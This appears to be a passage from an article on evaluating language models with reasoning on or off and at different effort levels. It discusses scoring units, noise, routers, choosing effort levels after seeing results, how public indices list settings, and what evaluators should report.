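Dropping the unreadable answers doesn't solve the problem. Of the 51 readable answers with reasoning, 39% were correct, compared with 19% of the 248 without it. But a model is more likely to finish within the limit on easy questions, so the questions in the two groups probably differ in difficulty.

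Even with complete answers, the unit of scoring can change the conclusion. Mayoral-Vilches also tested two much larger models on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges divided into 171 subtasks.

| Model | Subtasks, off | Subtasks, on | Whole challenges, off | Whole challenges, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alias3-max | 96 | 97 | 13 | 17 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 93 | 93 | 14 | 14 |

With reasoning on, alias3-max solved only one more subtask but completed four more challenges, an increase of nearly a third. If completing a challenge requires passing all its subtasks, each of those four challenges needed at least one newly solved subtask. Reasoning must then have helped on at least four subtasks and hurt on at least three.

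The gain in whole challenges is weak evidence of a benefit, since even a 4-to-0 split would occur by chance one time in eight. The near-zero change in subtasks is also less precise than it looks. If 30 subtasks flipped, the 95% range for alias3-max would be about −6 to +7 points. Each model had one attempt per subtask and at most five steps, so the results don't show whether reasoning would help more in a longer session.

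### Choosing a mode for each question

If some items pass only with reasoning on and others only with it off, a system that always picked the right mode would beat both. Its score would be

ceiling = score with reasoning off + share of items helped

For Qwen3-8B on IFEval, this is 75.0 + 5.2, or 80.2%, about five points above the better mode.

Noise inflates this figure because each item gets two chances to pass. For an item that passes with probability *p*, taking the better of two runs in the same mode adds *p*(1 − *p*). In the invented model above, where a quarter of the prompts pass 70% of the time, a second run in the same mode would add 5.25 points. That is as much as the apparent benefit of choosing between modes in Qwen3-8B. An evaluator should therefore compare the ceiling from one run in each mode with the ceiling from two runs in the better mode.

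A real system must also choose before it sees either answer. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measures how well models and separate "routers" make this choice. One part of the benchmark has 1,460 easy questions, such as how many centimetres are in a metre. The other has 610 hard problems, including mazes, logic puzzles and competition mathematics.

On the easy half, a correct answer loses credit as the trace grows. An answer after 200 reasoning tokens earns 0.8 of a point, and one after 1,000 or more earns nothing. The hard half counts only correct answers. If *a* and *b* are the scores on the two halves, the combined score is 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*), which stays low unless both are high. These are Qwen3-8B's results:

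| Mode | Easy, correct | Easy, after token penalty | Hard, correct | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 95.9 | 95.8 | 14.0 | 24.5 |
| Reasoning on | 98.1 | 16.3 | 47.7 | 24.3 |

The combined scores are almost equal, although the two modes fail in opposite ways. With reasoning on, the penalised score is low because the traces are long, not because of wrong answers. Reasoning made the model slightly more accurate on the easy questions too.

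The contrast between the benchmark's easy and hard questions comes from how they were selected. Most of the easy half consists of general questions that a non-reasoning model answered correctly in all eight attempts. The hard puzzles came from tasks on which a small model with reasoning beat a much larger one without it by more than ten points. The benchmark is therefore useful for comparing routers, but not for measuring how often ordinary questions need reasoning.

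Averaged over several Qwen3 models, the combined score was about 24 in either mode alone. A trained router that judged each question's difficulty raised it to 46.9. An ideal router that knew only which half of the test each question came from scored 61.2, so choosing the best mode for each individual question could score higher still. On the hard half, the trained router was 41.7% accurate, compared with 45.9% for reasoning on every question.

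### Picking the best effort level afterwards

Choosing an effort level after seeing the scores inflates results in the same way. *Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) asked nine current models to develop stock-trading strategies using data from 2022 and 2023, then tested each strategy on 2024. It ran each model at every effort level the model supports, 38 settings in total. Six of the nine models got their best overall score below their highest effort level.

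Three of the nine models peaked at their highest effort, which is weak evidence against high effort because each setting has only one reported run. If effort made no difference and the scores were pure noise, a model with five settings would peak at the highest one time in five. Across all nine models, we would expect between two and three to peak at their highest effort.

The results at the lowest setting look less like noise. Six models scored worst there, while chance would again predict two or three. The six include both models that could run without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Terra (33.1, against a best of 47.6) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (22.0, against 36.5). This is consistent with some reasoning helping and more reasoning adding no clear benefit, though this pattern too was identified only after the results were known.

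Because the benchmark scores 2022–2023 and 2024 separately, we can estimate how much of the advantage of picking the best effort level depends on hindsight. The average 2024 score across all effort levels is 36.6. Picking each model's best effort level using the 2024 scores themselves raises the average to 40.8. Picking it using the 2022–2023 scores raises the average only to 38.4, less than half as large an increase.

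### How public indices list effort levels

Artificial Analysis lists a model's modes and effort levels separately. One entry on its site is "DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (Reasoning, Max Effort)", and a chart that Willison describes has separate points for Kimi K3 and Kimi K3 at low effort. Readers can therefore compare settings, as long as both entries name their effort level.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale of general ability. The underlying data list effort levels separately, with labels such as "gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07_medium". But for the index, Epoch AI merges each model's settings and takes the highest score on each benchmark, to capture the upper end of what the model can do.

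The index's method suits its purpose, but one index value may combine a high-effort score on mathematics with a lower-effort score on something else, so the model may not have that profile at any single setting. If reasoning helps on one benchmark and hurts on another, the index includes only the gain. A model that Epoch tested at five effort levels also has more chances of scoring high by luck than a model it tested at one.

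### What to report

A reader can check a claim about reasoning if the evaluator publishes:

- the model version, the mode or effort level, and the prompts, decoding settings and token limits for each mode
- the score and number of items for each subtask, with the counts helped and hurt
- how often two runs in the same mode disagree
- the number of unfinished and unreadable answers, and the score with and without them
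- the reasoning and answer tokens used in each mode
- which groups and comparisons the evaluator chose before seeing the results

Token counts can reveal a broken baseline. Wani and colleagues found that a version of Grok 4.20 without reasoning produced 870,000 output tokens on an instruction-following test, while the version with reasoning produced 48,000. They suspected endless repetition or a similar fault and left the pair out of their averages. Full logs are even more useful. For most of its own runs, Epoch AI publishes every exchange, the scoring of each answer and the token counts, so outsiders can calculate the flips themselves.

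Which mode to test depends on what the evaluator wants to know. To estimate what users will get, an evaluator should fix the setting in advance and report the average result. To find the most a model can do, such as whether it can carry out a dangerous task at all, an evaluator should try both modes, or several effort levels if the model doesn't offer both. A model that fails with reasoning on may succeed with it off, for instance because its reasoning trace uses up the token limit or because it refuses more often with reasoning on.

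Splitting the attempts between modes also protects against guessing wrong about which mode is stronger. Suppose a model completes a task 30% of the time with reasoning off and 2% with it on, and the evaluator, who doesn't know this, has ten independent attempts. Ten attempts with reasoning on would have only an 18% chance of including at least one success, while five in each mode would have an 85% chance.
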